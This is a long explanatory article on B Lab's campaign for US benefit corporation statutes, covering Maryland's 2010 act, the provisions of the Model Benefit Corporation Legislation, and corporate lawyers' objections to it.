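# B Lab's campaign for benefit corporation laws and the Model Benefit Corporation Legislation

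## Why B Lab sought a new corporate law, and how Maryland passed the first one (2006–2010)

A benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter, the founding document it files with a state, legally binds it to pursue a benefit to society as well as profit. It can sell shares and pay dividends, and it owes tax like any other business. But its directors must consider how their decisions affect workers, customers, communities and the environment as well as shareholders. Maryland passed the first American benefit corporation law in April 2010, and most other states followed.

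B Lab, a small nonprofit based outside Philadelphia, and William H. Clark Jr., a corporate lawyer in the city, campaigned for the law and drafted a template for state legislatures to copy, the Model Benefit Corporation Legislation (the Model). B Lab also runs a private certification, and a company that holds it is called a Certified B Corporation, or B Corp. A company can be a B Corp without being a benefit corporation, and vice versa. B Lab created the certification first, then sought a law to do what the certification could not.

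### A certificate without a law behind it

Jay Coen Gilbert and Bart Houlahan, friends from Stanford University, built the basketball shoe and clothing company AND1 into a $250 million business and sold it in 2005. B Lab's *20 Years of the B Corp Movement, Part One* (2026) traces B Lab's origin to that sale. AND1 had prided itself on fair labor practices, community giving and good benefits, but the new owners dropped them, and nothing in the company's structure prevented this. In 2006 the two men founded B Lab with Andrew Kassoy, another Stanford friend, who had spent sixteen years in private equity and was an early investor in AND1. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Nonprofit certifies businesses that do good* (2009) also counts Houlahan's wife Chrissy, another AND1 veteran, among the creators. In RSF Social Finance's *B Lab Seeds a Movement Toward a New Kind of Corporation* (2012), Houlahan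 described the aim as giving companies a way to grow, raise capital and even be sold while keeping their mission.

The founders started with certification. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nonprofit Group Devises Credentials for Socially Conscious Businesses* (2010), a company had to score at least 80 out of 200 points on a long questionnaire about its treatment of employees, suppliers, customers, its town and the environment. It then paid an annual fee of $500 to $25,000, depending on revenue. Eighty-one companies certified in 2007, and by the autumn of 2010 there were more than 300.

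B Lab also required a certified company to amend its charter to say that its directors would consider employees, suppliers, communities and the environment as well as shareholders. Coen Gilbert told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that this was "a big deal" because no marketing manager can do it; the chief executive has to decide, and the shareholders have to approve. The clause's effect, though, depended on the law that governed the charter. B Lab could take its trademark away from a company that broke its word, but it could not control what a judge would decide the directors owed to a shareholder who sued them.

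Corporate law in the United States is state law. A company chooses where to incorporate, and that state's statutes and courts determine its directors' duties wherever it does business. *Benefit Corporation Legislation, Version 1.0* (Deskins, 2012) recounts how state legislatures once granted charters one at a time, mostly to churches, cities and charities, and among businesses typically to banks, insurers and public works, until New York passed the first general incorporation act in 1811 and other states followed. B Lab therefore faced fifty state laws instead of a single national one, and Delaware's was far more important than the rest.

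B Lab's campaign began in California in 2008, when it backed Assembly Bill 2944, Assemblyman Mark Leno's proposal for a constituency statute. Such laws permit directors to consider employees, communities and others besides shareholders, but usually don't require them to. California's code told directors to act in the best interests of "the corporation and its shareholders". Corporate Law and Governance's *USA* (2008), published while the bill was pending, reported that it would add a list of other matters directors could consider. According to LittleSis' *Advanced by California Assembly Bill 2944*, an entry in a database of ties between organizations, the business law section of the state bar and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, and Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger vetoed it along with 92 others during a fight over the budget. LittleSis also says he encouraged legislators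 to study alternative business models that would adequately protect shareholders. A separate type of corporation that companies could choose to adopt fits that description much better than a change to the rules for every company in the state.

Clark became involved the next year. His background made him an unlikely ally. He had written Pennsylvania's 1988 corporation law and its 1994 law on limited liability companies, and had designed a North Dakota statute meant to address institutional shareholders' complaints about governance. He had also sat on the American Bar Association's Corporate Laws Committee, which maintains the Model Business Corporation Act, the template for most states' general corporation laws. According to Pioneers Post's *The unexpected evangelist*, B Lab became Clark's client in 2009, and he was "very much a sceptic" at first. B Lab and Clark then worked with lawyers from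 several states on model legislation. In an article excerpted by LittleSis, Kassoy described the plan as learning from the California defeat and going somewhat further.

### What directors owe, and when

Clark made his fullest legal case for the new form in *How Benefit Corporations Are Redefining the Purpose of Business Corporations* (2012), written with Babson, a colleague at the law firm Drinker Biddle & Reath. Clark and Babson argue that existing law does not accommodate a company that wants to put its mission ahead of some of its profit. They criticize shareholder primacy, the view that directors must run a corporation for the financial interest of its shareholders. The case usually cited for this view is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), in which the Michigan Supreme Court ordered the company to pay a special dividend and remarked that a business corporation exists "primarily for the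 profit of the stockholders". There has long been disagreement about how binding that remark is. Clark and Babson concede that some scholars read the case as being about the mistreatment of minority shareholders, and that the American Law Institute, a body that restates the law, allows companies to spend reasonable sums on the public good.

Constituency statutes let directors consider the interests of workers and others besides shareholders, and by Clark and Babson's count thirty-three states had one. Most date from the 1980s, when legislatures wanted to give the boards of local companies a reason to refuse hostile takeover bids. The statutes give very little guidance on how to weigh workers' interests against shareholders', and very few court decisions clarify it. In those decisions, judges tended to fall back on shareholders' interests. Scholars disagree about what the statutes mean. Jonathan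 Macey treats them as tie-breakers, usable only when helping others does shareholders no demonstrable harm, while Judd Sneirson thinks they let directors put other interests first. Delaware, the legal home of more than half of American public companies and 63 percent of the Fortune 500, has no such statute.

Clark and Babson base their argument on Delaware case law because courts in other states often look to Delaware. Under that case law, directors' freedom depends on what they are doing at the time.

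Directors have a great deal of discretion in day-to-day business. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that they acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company, and it will not second-guess a decision that has some rational connection to shareholder value. Giving to local charities easily meets this test, since goodwill may bring in customers. Clark and Babson worry about decisions that can't be justified this way, such as selling health insurance below the market price to people who otherwise have none, or continuing to pay more to buy from sustainable suppliers without ever recovering the extra cost.

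Directors have less discretion when they are fighting off a takeover, because courts suspect that they may be protecting their own seats. Under *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985), the business judgment rule protects them only if they first show that they faced a real threat to the company's policy and effectiveness, and that their response was reasonable in relation to it. They may consider employees or the community, but doing so must bring some benefit to shareholders.

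Directors lose their freedom to weigh other interests once the company is for sale. In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors in an auction must get the best price reasonably available for the shareholders, and that concern for anyone else is inappropriate while active bidders compete. Suits over *Revlon* are common because it is often unclear when a company counts as being for sale.

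The campaign's favorite example was Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker known for its social causes. Its share price had languished for years when bidders appeared in the late 1990s. According to Deskins, the founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, resisted an offer from the rival Dreyer's in 1998 and joined other investors in a bid of $38 a share, nearly double the share price a few months earlier. Unilever then offered $43.60, and the board accepted in April 2000. Cohen later said that the law had required the directors to sell against their wishes. An investor in the losing bid complained that the board had to take the highest offer or face a lawsuit.

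The Ben & Jerry's story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. No court ordered the sale; the directors acted on what they thought a court would do. Vermont appears on Clark and Babson's own list of states with constituency statutes (the list shows the law about a decade after the sale), so it is not obvious that Delaware's auction rule bound the board. Unilever also promised a lot, including 7.5 percent of Ben & Jerry's profits for a foundation and no job cuts. The episode does show that directors and their advisers believed in *Revlon* strongly enough to act on it, and such a belief can determine whether a company is sold, even if the belief is wrong.

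The campaign later got a much better example involving takeover defenses, but it came too late to have inspired the campaign. The Delaware Court of Chancery decided *eBay v. Newmark* in September 2010, five months after Maryland's governor had signed the new law. The case concerned craigslist, a classified advertising company that charged only for job advertisements in certain cities and apartment listings in New York, and had no interest in charging for more. eBay had bought a minority stake. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, who controlled craigslist, feared that eBay would take over after their deaths and push the site to make more money, so they adopted a rights plan, or "poison pill", that restricted eBay's ability to buy more shares or to sell its own to outsiders. The court struck down the plan under *Unocal*, writing that directors of a for-profit Delaware corporation could not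 use such a device to defend a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization". Coen Gilbert was citing the decision within weeks. He told Capital News Service that it showed shareholder value was "the only game in town" for ordinary corporations, and that Maryland had therefore created a different kind.

### Whether a new form was needed

Many corporate lawyers thought, and still think, that the campaign was solving a nonexistent problem. Tu (2016), in *Socially Conscious Corporations and Shareholder Profit*, points out that no rule forbids an ordinary corporation to pursue social aims. Kroger, Macy's and Dow Chemical each gave away more than five percent of a year's profit, and nobody thinks their directors broke the law. The shoe company TOMS, Tu's main example, could give away a pair for every pair it sold and explain the practice as a way to attract customers. Shareholders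 who want a firmer commitment can write one into the charter.

Joo (2025), in *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?*, goes further and calls the statutes redundant. Joo argues that directors have no enforceable duty to enrich shareholders, because courts ask only whether they acted in bad faith. Joo's best case is *Kahn v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Delaware Supreme Court let stand Occidental Petroleum's decision to build a $50 million museum for its chief executive's private art collection, on little more than the company's word that the museum brought goodwill. Joo considers the language about stockholder wealth in *eBay* unnecessary to the result, because the court had already found that Newmark and Buckmaster adopted the pill to punish eBay for competing with them, which was enough to invalidate it.

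Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, reads *eBay* the other way, as a real holding that directors may not treat any interest except the stockholders' as an end in itself. Joo replies that Strine describes only a director who *admits* to having put something else first, so the supposed duty to maximize wealth is only a duty not to admit doing otherwise.

But that concedes a lot. A company with a social mission generally wants to announce it, to customers and investors alike, and it is an odd sort of freedom that lasts only as long as the directors keep quiet about their reasons. Clark and Babson make this point with help from Macey, who noted that the law encourages managers to dress up whatever they do as long-term shareholder value. Uncertainty does harm by itself, they add, since a director who might win a lawsuit would still rather not have one. Tu accepts that the uncertainty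 is real, and that a benefit corporation statute works as a safe harbor for companies that elect the form. His complaint is that everyone else stays exactly where they were, or ends up worse off if judges start to infer that an ordinary corporation must be for profit alone. (Maryland's statute tells courts to draw no such inference.)

Supporters also reply that Tu and Joo describe only what directors are permitted to do. Directors may look after workers or rivers, but their successors may stop. This reply holds whoever is right about *eBay*. Founders and investors who expect to end up in the minority want directors to be *obliged* to consider the mission, and shareholders to have a right to sue when they don't. Neither the business judgment rule nor a constituency statute provides that. A charter amendment might, though it would work better in some states than in others. Joo notes that California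 forbids ordinary corporations to add to the standard statement of their purposes, except to limit those purposes. A company there would have to word its commitment as something other than a purpose.

The claim that the law *prevented* companies from doing good seems overstated, at least for daily business. There is a stronger case for a ready-made commitment that founders can adopt and outsiders can recognize. But such a commitment only partly addresses the experience that led to B Lab, the sale of AND1. AND1's owners sold the company without being forced to by a court or a hostile bidder. Under the Maryland act, stockholders can vote to end a company's benefit status, so a buyer who acquires all the shares can remove the commitment.

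Jeff Trexler, then a professor of social entrepreneurship at Pace University, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the more such companies insist on being special, the easier they are to marginalize. Trexler also correctly predicted that legislatures would like these bills because they cost nothing and made for good publicity.

### Maryland, 2010

Jamie Raskin, a Democratic state senator from Montgomery County, asked one of B Lab's founders how soon the group could supply a draft. Within a week, B Lab produced a bill fitted to Maryland's corporation law. Raskin and Senator Brian Frosh introduced it as Senate Bill 690 in February 2010, and Delegate Brian Feldman introduced a companion bill, House Bill 1009, five days later. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2010) projected almost no cost. It describes B Lab as "an impartial third party" that rates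 companies, although B Lab had helped draft the bill.

Legislators made important changes to the bill before passing it. The Maryland General Assembly's *Corporations* (2010), the enacted version of the House bill, shows the deleted words beside the new ones. The original bill created a "B (for-benefit) corporation", a name close to B Lab's own trademark, and the amended bill called it a benefit corporation. The original let a company report on its social performance using factors it identified itself. The amendments required the company to use an independent third-party standard and to post the report on its website, if it had one. They also replaced a special two-thirds vote for becoming or ceasing to be a benefit corporation with the state's ordinary procedure for charter amendments.

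B Lab's press release, published on CSRwire as *Maryland First State in Union to Pass Benefit Corporation Legislation* (2010), combines votes on two different bills. It gives the vote as 44–0 in the Senate and 135–5 in the House of Delegates. The Maryland General Assembly's file on Senate Bill 690, Raskin's bill, lists votes of 44–0 in the Senate and 125–13 in the House, and the Assembly's roll call confirms the thirteen noes. The 135–5 vote was on House Bill 1009, which then passed the Senate 47–0, according to the Assembly's file on that bill. No senator voted against either bill, and LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2010) shows 30 Democrats and 14 Republicans in favor of Raskin's.

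Governor Martin O'Malley signed both bills on 13 April 2010, as chapters 97 and 98 of that year's laws. "Milton Friedman would have loved this," Kassoy said in the release, referring to the economist best known for arguing that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. The comparison suited a Republican audience and was partly fair, since the law compelled nobody and investors who disliked the form could put their money elsewhere. Coen Gilbert called the law the first systemic response to the problems behind the financial crisis.

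Just before the act took effect on 1 October, Clark told Capital News Service that for-profit corporations in Maryland had until then been able to consider only shareholders' interests, except when control of the company was changing hands. This account is stricter than the one in his later article, where he wrote that directors have wide discretion in daily business. The exception also means that a Maryland board facing a takeover bid already had some of the latitude that Ben & Jerry's directors believed they lacked. For Maryland companies, the new law therefore did more to change daily business, and to turn permission to consider other interests into a duty, than to address the takeover problem that its promoters often discussed.

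Raskin wanted Maryland to become "the Delaware of benefit corporations". Tebabu Assefa planned to be first in line on opening day to register Blessed Coffee, a venture that would import beans from an Ethiopian growers' cooperative and give half its profits to community groups. Lateral Line, a fishing clothing company in Easton already certified by B Lab, was also converting. Coen Gilbert told a conference that eleven companies had registered by the following Monday, according to Wallace (2010) in *New 'Benefit Corporation' Legislation Takes Effect in Maryland*. Douglas (2011), in *15 Firms Sign up for New Md. Law Establishing 'Benefit' Corporations*, reported twelve applicants on the first day. They included the Big Bad Woof, a pet store in Takoma Park whose owner wanted customers to be able to hold her to her promises. Fifteen companies had signed up by late January 2011, almost four months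 after the law took effect.

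## What the Model Benefit Corporation Legislation requires

The Maryland act that the state's first fifteen benefit corporations signed up to had only eight short sections. Clark kept adding to the draft as he took it to other states, and by early 2012 he had written every benefit corporation bill introduced or passed in an American legislature. Most states later based their statutes on his text (Murray, 2014, in *Social Enterprise Innovation*). The *Benefit Corporation White Paper* (2012), a draft for the American Bar Association's Corporate Laws Committee, goes through the Model as it stood that September. B Lab later changed several clauses but kept most of the structure.

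### Getting in and getting out

A new company becomes a benefit corporation by stating in its charter that it is one. An existing company has to amend its charter, and the Model requires a two-thirds vote of the shareholders to do so. Giving up the status requires the same vote. Each class of shares votes separately, even a class that normally has no vote, so holders of slightly more than a third of any class can block either change. The *Mississippi Benefit Corporation Act*, a 2025 bill in the Mississippi Legislature, still contains this voting rule under its usual name, the "minimum status vote".

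The Model does not expressly entitle outvoted shareholders to sell their shares back to the company at an appraised price. California and Florida do, according to a table by Murray in *Legislative Guide B Corps*, a 2018 handbook for people trying to pass these laws. A benefit corporation can't use its charter or bylaws to relax the statute's requirements.

### Why a good cause is not enough

Every benefit corporation must have the purpose of creating general public benefit. The 2012 text defines this as "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". The impact must come from the company's business and operations, and the company must assess it against a third-party standard.

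The charter may also name one or more specific public benefits. The Model's list covers useful products for poor or underserved people, economic opportunity beyond ordinary job creation, the environment, health, the arts and sciences, and capital for other organizations with a public purpose. It ends with a catch-all for any other particular benefit. Naming one of these does not reduce the general obligation.

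Clark and Babson explain the general requirement with an imaginary corporation that gives 95 percent of its profits to charity but earns them by using child labor, buying raw materials from unsustainable sources and dumping hazardous waste. This corporation is not operating as a benefit corporation should. A company that runs its operations responsibly qualifies without donating anything. In their account, the founders and investors who wanted the law had no interest in a company that cut its waste while raising its carbon emissions.

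This breadth makes the requirement vague. The model legislation sets no numerical threshold for a "material" impact, and "taken as a whole" seems to let a company offset some harm with a larger good.

### What directors must consider

Directors of a benefit corporation "shall consider" the effects of any action, or of a decision not to act, on:

- the shareholders;
- the workers of the company, its subsidiaries and its suppliers;
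- customers, as beneficiaries of the company's public benefit purposes;
- the community and society, including the places where the company, its subsidiaries and its suppliers operate;
- the local and global environment;
- the company's short-term and long-term interests, including any advantage in staying independent;
- the company's ability to achieve its general and specific benefit purposes.

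Directors may consider other groups and factors. Officers have a similar duty when they have discretion over a matter that may materially affect the public benefit.

The word "shall" is the main difference from the permissive constituency statutes. The early benefit corporation statutes also declare that creating public benefit is in the best interests of the corporation. Clark and Babson wanted this declaration so that courts would not presume the company's financial interests come first.

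The Model does not rank the interests directors must consider. A company can write a priority into its charter, but if it doesn't, its directors need not favor any group on the list, including shareholders. The Model also does not require a particular result. Clark and Babson describe the duty as one to follow a decision-making process that considers all the listed groups. Joo criticizes the Model for requiring directors to consider other interests but not to do anything for them. A board that considers how closing a factory would affect the town has complied even if it then closes the factory.

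### The third-party standard

Shareholders of an ordinary company can judge its directors by its financial accounts. No comparable convention exists for social and environmental performance, so the Model requires each company to measure itself against a standard written by someone else. Clark and Babson call this requirement in many ways the heart of the legislation. They list four tests that the standard must pass, taken from California's 2011 statute.

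The standard must be *comprehensive*, covering the effects of the business on workers, customers, the community and the environment, so a label for organic food or energy efficiency is too narrow.

The third-party standard must be *independent*. The organization that develops it can have no material financial relationship with the company. Representatives of an industry, or of the businesses that the standard assesses, can fill no more than a third of the organization's governing body, and they cannot materially finance the organization.

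It must be *credible*, meaning the organization draws on the necessary expertise, consults a balance of interested groups, and allows at least 30 days for public comment.

Finally, the standard must be *transparent*. The public must be able to see its criteria, how they are weighted, who controls and funds the standard, and how it is revised.

The company chooses the standard. Clark and Babson think standards from several organizations would qualify, including the Global Reporting Initiative, Green Seal, Underwriters Laboratories, Green America and B Lab. B Lab offers its assessment tool free but collects certification fees from companies it assesses. Whether those fees amount to material financing presumably depends on whether one counts them individually or together.

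A company could choose whichever standard makes it look best, so the Model requires it to explain how and why it chose its standard and to disclose any connection with the organization behind it. Clark and Babson expected market forces to provide any further check. The Model's definition of a standard doesn't set a passing score, as B Lab's certification does.

The *White Paper* raised the opposite concern, that the tests were too strict. A social justice group might not write a standard because it lacked environmental expertise, and a company with one specific mission could not rely on a specialist body's measure of that mission. The draft also identified South Carolina as the only state to have adopted the 30-day comment period, but the California statute that Clark and Babson quote also contains it.

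No outsider has to check the company's assessment. Clark and Babson give four reasons for leaving out an audit:

1. Free standards exist but free verification does not, and the cost would put off the small businesses most interested in the form.
2. Ordinary corporations do not have to audit their financial reports either.
3. Directors who publish false or misleading information already risk a fraud suit.
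4. Companies that want more trust can pay for verification and advertise it.

The cost argument is persuasive for a pet store. The comparison with financial reports works only for private companies, since listed companies need audited accounts. A fraud suit also depends on someone discovering that the report is false, which is much of an audit's purpose.

### The annual report and the benefit director

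The benefit report is due within 120 days of the end of the fiscal year, or together with any other annual report to shareholders. It must describe how the company pursued general public benefit and any specific benefit, how far it succeeded, and what hindered it. It must also contain the assessment against the third-party standard. The company has to apply that standard consistently from year to year or explain why it did not. The report must also state the directors' pay and name known holders of 5 percent or more of the shares.

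The company sends the report to its shareholders, posts it on its website and files it with the state. A company without a website must give a copy to anyone who asks. The public version may omit directors' pay and confidential business information. Murray's table lists no express penalty in the Model for a company that fails to post its report, and many companies have not complied. Massachusetts's *Chapter 156E*, however, prohibits a company from advertising itself as a benefit corporation without full compliance.

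The 2012 text made a benefit director mandatory. This director writes an opinion for the report on whether the company acted in accordance with its benefit purposes and whether its directors and officers considered the required interests. The opinion must describe any failures. The benefit director must be independent, which means having had no job at the company in the past three years, no close relative among its executive officers in that time, and no stake of 5 percent or more. The benefit director is personally liable only for self-dealing, willful misconduct or a knowing violation of law. A company may also appoint a benefit officer to prepare the report.

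### Who can sue, and for what

The Model allows only one type of lawsuit over public benefit, the benefit enforcement proceeding. A plaintiff can claim that the company failed to pursue or create general public benefit or a specific benefit named in its charter, or that someone violated a duty under the statute, such as the duty to publish a report.

Under the 2012 text, the company itself could sue, and any shareholder or director could bring a derivative suit on its behalf. So could owners of at least 5 percent of a parent company, and a company could add other plaintiffs in its charter or bylaws. Being intended beneficiaries does not give workers, neighbors and customers a right to sue. Clark and Babson defend this exclusion, arguing that liability of unknown size would discourage companies from adopting the form.

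A benefit corporation does not owe money damages for failing to pursue or create public benefit. There is no precedent for calculating such damages, and Clark and Babson wanted courts to focus on injunctions, which order a company to do what it volunteered to do. In California, a court can award legal expenses to a winning plaintiff if the company broke the rules without justification.

These limits leave few people with both the right and a reason to sue. A derivative plaintiff gets no payout, and the people who suffer most from a broken promise may own no shares. Clark and Babson seem to have accepted this. They tell lawyers that the main check on directors is the shareholders' power to elect them, and warn that directors could abuse the benefit corporation's flexibility if those elections are weak.

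### An example: two bids for a soap company

Suppose a benefit corporation makes soap and has 1,000,000 shares of a single class. The founders hold 35 percent, an investment fund 64 percent and a former employee 1 percent. One buyer offers $50 a share in cash, or $50 million, and plans to close the plant, dismiss its 120 workers and drop the benefit status. Another offers $44 a share, or $44 million, and would keep the plant, the workers and the benefit status. Accepting the lower bid would cost the fund $3.84 million, the founders $2.1 million and the former employee $60,000.

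The Model requires the directors to consider how each sale, or refusing both, would affect everyone on the list. The missing $6 million counts as an effect on shareholders, and the directors consider it alongside the effects on jobs, the town, the suppliers and the environment.

The Model permits directors to choose either bid or neither, unless the charter sets a priority. In California, New York, South Carolina and Virginia, they may also consider a bidder's resources, intentions and past conduct, so they could ask whether the second buyer has kept such promises before. The Model does not make the buyer keep its promises this time, so the directors would need a contract for that.

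Their choice may not be final, because the first buyer could make an offer directly to the shareholders. If the fund and the former employee both sold, the buyer would own 65 percent, just short of the two-thirds it needs to end the benefit status, so the founders could preserve that status by refusing to sell. But 65 percent would normally be enough to elect a new board, which could consider the 120 workers, as the statute requires, and still close the plant.

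If the directors recommend the lower bid, a court would have to decide whether *Revlon*, the Delaware rule that directors selling a company must get the best price, still applies. The fund might argue that it does. The directors would reply that, under benefit corporation statutes, they can consider other interests without breaching their general duties. Vermont's statute also helps them by providing that no higher standard of care applies when control is at stake.

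Damages are also uncertain. Clark and Babson accept that a shareholder can still bring a traditional suit if directors neglect shareholders' financial interests, and under B Lab's commentary on the Model, the limits on benefit enforcement proceedings do not apply to suits for other breaches of duty. The fund would therefore frame its case as an ordinary breach and ask for its $3.84 million. If that worked, shareholders could recover money for complaints about price but not for complaints about the mission.

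If the directors instead recommend the higher bid, the founders can bring a benefit enforcement proceeding, but the 120 workers cannot. The founders would have to show more than a poor choice, since the directors' duty is only to consider the effects of their decision. *A Strong First Step* (2026) predicts that judges will defer to directors here just as they do under the business judgment rule in ordinary companies. A board with careful minutes would probably win whichever bid it recommended, though *Legislative Guide B Corps* reported in 2018 that no court had yet ruled on the benefit corporation form.

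### How the text changed

| | Maryland's act, 2010 | The Model, 2012 | Later versions of the Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public benefit | Impact through a combination of specific benefits, measured by a third-party standard | Impact "taken as a whole", assessed against a third-party standard | Impact "taken as a whole", with no mention of a standard in the definition |
| Benefit director | None | Mandatory | Mandatory only for publicly traded companies |
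| Special lawsuit | None | Benefit enforcement proceeding | Benefit enforcement proceeding |
| Shareholding needed to sue | Not specified | None | 2 percent of a class of shares |
| Money damages from the company for failing to create benefit | Not addressed | Excluded | Excluded |

Accounts of Maryland's definition differ. Clark and Babson cite it alongside California's and treat Vermont's as identical to California's. The *White Paper* groups Maryland with Vermont and New Jersey, whose definitions refer to specific benefits. The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 1009* (2010) supports the *White Paper*, since the bill requires a material, positive impact "through activities that promote a combination of specific public benefits".

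Under Maryland's wording, a company might point to two or three good projects and say that it had done enough. The generous company that employs children in Clark's example would have a better argument in Maryland than under the 2012 Model, which covers the whole business.

Maryland's act also required less in other ways. Directors had to consider only the first five interests on the later list, so they did not have to consider the value of the company staying independent. The third-party standard had to be independent and transparent, but the act did not define independence or require the standard's developers to have any expertise. Companies did not have to explain their choice of standard or file their reports with the state.

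The later changes mostly loosened the requirements on companies. Joo cites a draft of the Model dated 24 June 2014, using an archived copy because B Lab's website no longer carries the text. Bloomberg Law's *Benefit Corporations*, from 2017 or later, quotes a definition of general public benefit that doesn't mention a third-party standard. A company still needs such a standard for its report, but the definition no longer uses it to test whether the company has created a benefit. The Arizona State Legislature's *10-2402. Definitions* keeps the older wording.

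The minimum shareholding appears in an undated version of the model legislation, which Prince's *B Lab Statutory Model* reproduces for students of entrepreneurship law. In Murray's table, Pennsylvania's statute, which took effect in January 2013, is the first with a second version of the rule on who may sue, so the change probably dates from about then. The version Prince reproduces also drops individual directors from the list of those who may sue. The soap company's former employee, who holds 1 percent of the shares, could have sued under the 2012 text but not under this one. In a listed company worth $5 billion, a plaintiff or group would need about $100 million in shares.

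States changed the model from the start. Hawaii required directors to consider the shareholders and the company's benefit purposes, but made considering the other interests optional. Louisiana removed the catch-all from the list of specific benefits and added historic preservation and urban beautification. New York raised the required vote to three-quarters and left out the benefit enforcement proceeding. It also let a company's charter or bylaws extend directors' duties to the beneficiaries. The *White Paper* interpreted this as allowing a company to invite the public to sue it.

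B Lab's certification gave it some leverage over such edits. *Legislative Guide B Corps* warns that some changes to the Model could leave a state's law short of what B Lab requires of certified companies, and it advises supporters to involve B Lab during drafting.

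## Corporate lawyers' objections and the rival statutes (2009–2022)

State legislators often leave the drafting of corporation law to committees of practicing lawyers. B Lab's campaign bypassed some of those committees. Their members objected to clauses in the Model and, in Colorado at least, to how B Lab promoted it. Several of them wrote their own statutes.

### The Corporate Laws Committee changes its question

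In 1990, a majority of the American Bar Association's Corporate Laws Committee had decided against a related idea, adding a constituency provision to the Model Business Corporation Act (MBCA). The committee thought that many of the existing constituency statutes merely confirmed that directors could consider workers or towns as far as this related to shareholder value, which courts already allowed. Indiana's statute went further and said that directors need not treat any one group's interest as the controlling factor. The committee wrote that reading the other statutes that broadly would be a change "so radical" that it should follow only extensive deliberation.

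The *Benefit Corporation White Paper*, in its draft of 4 September 2012, says the 1990 paper called *mandatory* consideration of other interests radical, although the passage it quotes is about permissive statutes. Drawing on the Delaware judge William Allen, the draft contrasts the view that a company is its shareholders' property with the view that it is an institution serving several groups at once. It suggests that nobody may ever settle which view is better, so the law might offer both and let companies choose. An opt-in form avoids a major objection to constituency statutes, which was that they imposed the second view on every corporation in a state.

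The draft seems less supportive of how much the Model regulates. It raises the question of whether a statute should be "enabling or regulatory", and notes that a looser law could permit directors to put other interests ahead of profit. A company that wanted the Model's full rules could then write them into its charter.

The draft's "Committee Recommendation" section only lists matters to think about and doesn't record a decision. The committee published a final version in *The Business Lawyer* in 2013, but it did not write a benefit corporation chapter for the MBCA until 2019.

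### What the lawyers disliked in the Model

Callison (2013), in *Benefit Corporations, Innovation, and Statutory Design*, sets out a detailed case against the Model. He is a Denver lawyer who took the bar's side in the Colorado dispute. He shows his dislike of B Lab by shortening its name to "Blab", but his objections are specific enough to judge on their merits.

Callison calls the duty to pursue general public benefit illiberal, because it lets shareholders choose a goal other than profit but prescribes what that goal must be. He imagines a company that puts its headquarters in a small Colorado town so that employees can walk or cycle to work, and spends a tenth of its profits on technology education in the town's schools. Under the Model, its directors would also have to consider the global environment and every community where a supplier has an office, which could complicate even the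 purchase of toilet paper. He also wonders whether a brewery could ever be sure that its effect on society, "taken as a whole", was positive.

Clark and Babson are concerned about companies that do good in one place and harm in another. This is a good reason to make a company consider all its effects, but a weaker reason to require a positive impact on society and the environment from a company with local aims that does little harm. A statute can make companies consider all their effects without requiring that positive impact, and Delaware's does roughly that.

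The list of interests that directors must consider drew two complaints. The first is that directors can justify almost any decision, including a self-serving one, by citing some public benefit. Lidstone (2012), in the Law Week Colorado article *Benefit Corporations*, warned that shareholders would have no recourse if directors gave public benefit complete priority over shareholders' interests. The second complaint, which Callison takes from the law professor Mark Loewenstein, is that directors with so many interests to consider may be unable to decide anything. Callison adds that many directors will favor shareholders anyway, because shareholders hire and fire them.

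Clark and Babson wanted directors to have this flexibility. Callison reads the clause that lets a charter rank the interests as allowing priority only for public benefit purposes, not for shareholders. Patagonia's *A Legislative Guide to Benefit Corporations*, the 2018 handbook for supporters to which Clark and a B Lab employee contributed, replies that shareholders keep almost all their usual rights. The committee's draft also says that shareholders lose only the ability to sue over whether directors put them first. This should reassure a shareholder with enough votes to change the board, but it is much less reassuring for a small one.

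Corporate lawyers were most suspicious of the compulsory third-party standard, which some said served B Lab's business. Lidstone wrote that Colorado's bill took a page and a half to define the standard and that only a few existing standards, "or perhaps only one", would satisfy the definition. He accused B Lab of fitting the law to a "national marketing plan". Callison said he had reviewed numerous standards that B Lab considered acceptable and found each of them deficient in some respect.

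Clark and Babson point out that companies were free to choose a standard and that the drafters based the tests on the criteria of established standards bodies and regulators. They also cite a free report listing more than 100 organizations that rate corporate sustainability. But these organizations do not necessarily meet the Model's rules on breadth, independence and public comment, so the number doesn't show how much choice companies had. Still, the law never required B Lab's paid certification. The critics' claim that B Lab stood to gain from the requirement is better supported than their claim that it had a monopoly.

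Lawyers also disliked rules that a charter cannot relax. Under the text Callison examined, a sale of substantially all the company's assets also requires the two-thirds vote of every class of shares, and the company can't lower that figure. Clark and Babson argue that mandatory rules make the commitment "both clear and lasting", and outsiders would have little reason to rely on a promise that directors could quietly change. But this reasoning does not require every rule to be mandatory. According to the committee's draft, California, Hawaii, Maryland, New Jersey and Virginia left out the ban on relaxing the statute, and it was unclear whether a company there could opt out of particular rules. Callison found that B Lab's supporters would give up the benefit director provision when pushed.

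A related complaint was that the Model gave no buyout right to investors who had bought into an ordinary company and then lost the vote to convert it to a benefit corporation. According to Callison, B Lab generally did not promote such a right because companies might lack the cash, and paying would take money from the business and its mission. Virginia instead protects these shareholders by requiring a unanimous vote to convert.

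Callison also feared that shareholders would bring benefit enforcement proceedings to extract settlements. The ban on damages for failing to create benefit weakens that threat, although a company may still pay to avoid the expense of a lawsuit.

Some of the lawyers' worries applied to any version of the form. Lidstone complained in 2012 that B Lab had ignored federal tax law, under which a company might be unable to deduct spending on its public purpose as a business expense. Lidstone (2013) raised the same problem with the Colorado act, which the bar had helped write. He added that pension trustees, who must invest for financial return, might breach their duties by buying shares in such a company.

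Critics of the low-profit limited liability company (L3C) made a different argument. Vermont introduced the L3C in 2008 for companies with a charitable or educational purpose, hoping to attract investment from charitable foundations. According to Patagonia's guide, critics called it redundant and feared that the words "low-profit" would put off ordinary investors. Foundations also still had to check that the money served their own purposes. These objections do not apply to benefit corporations, because they do not depend on foundation money or advertise low profits.

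### Looser forms in California and Washington

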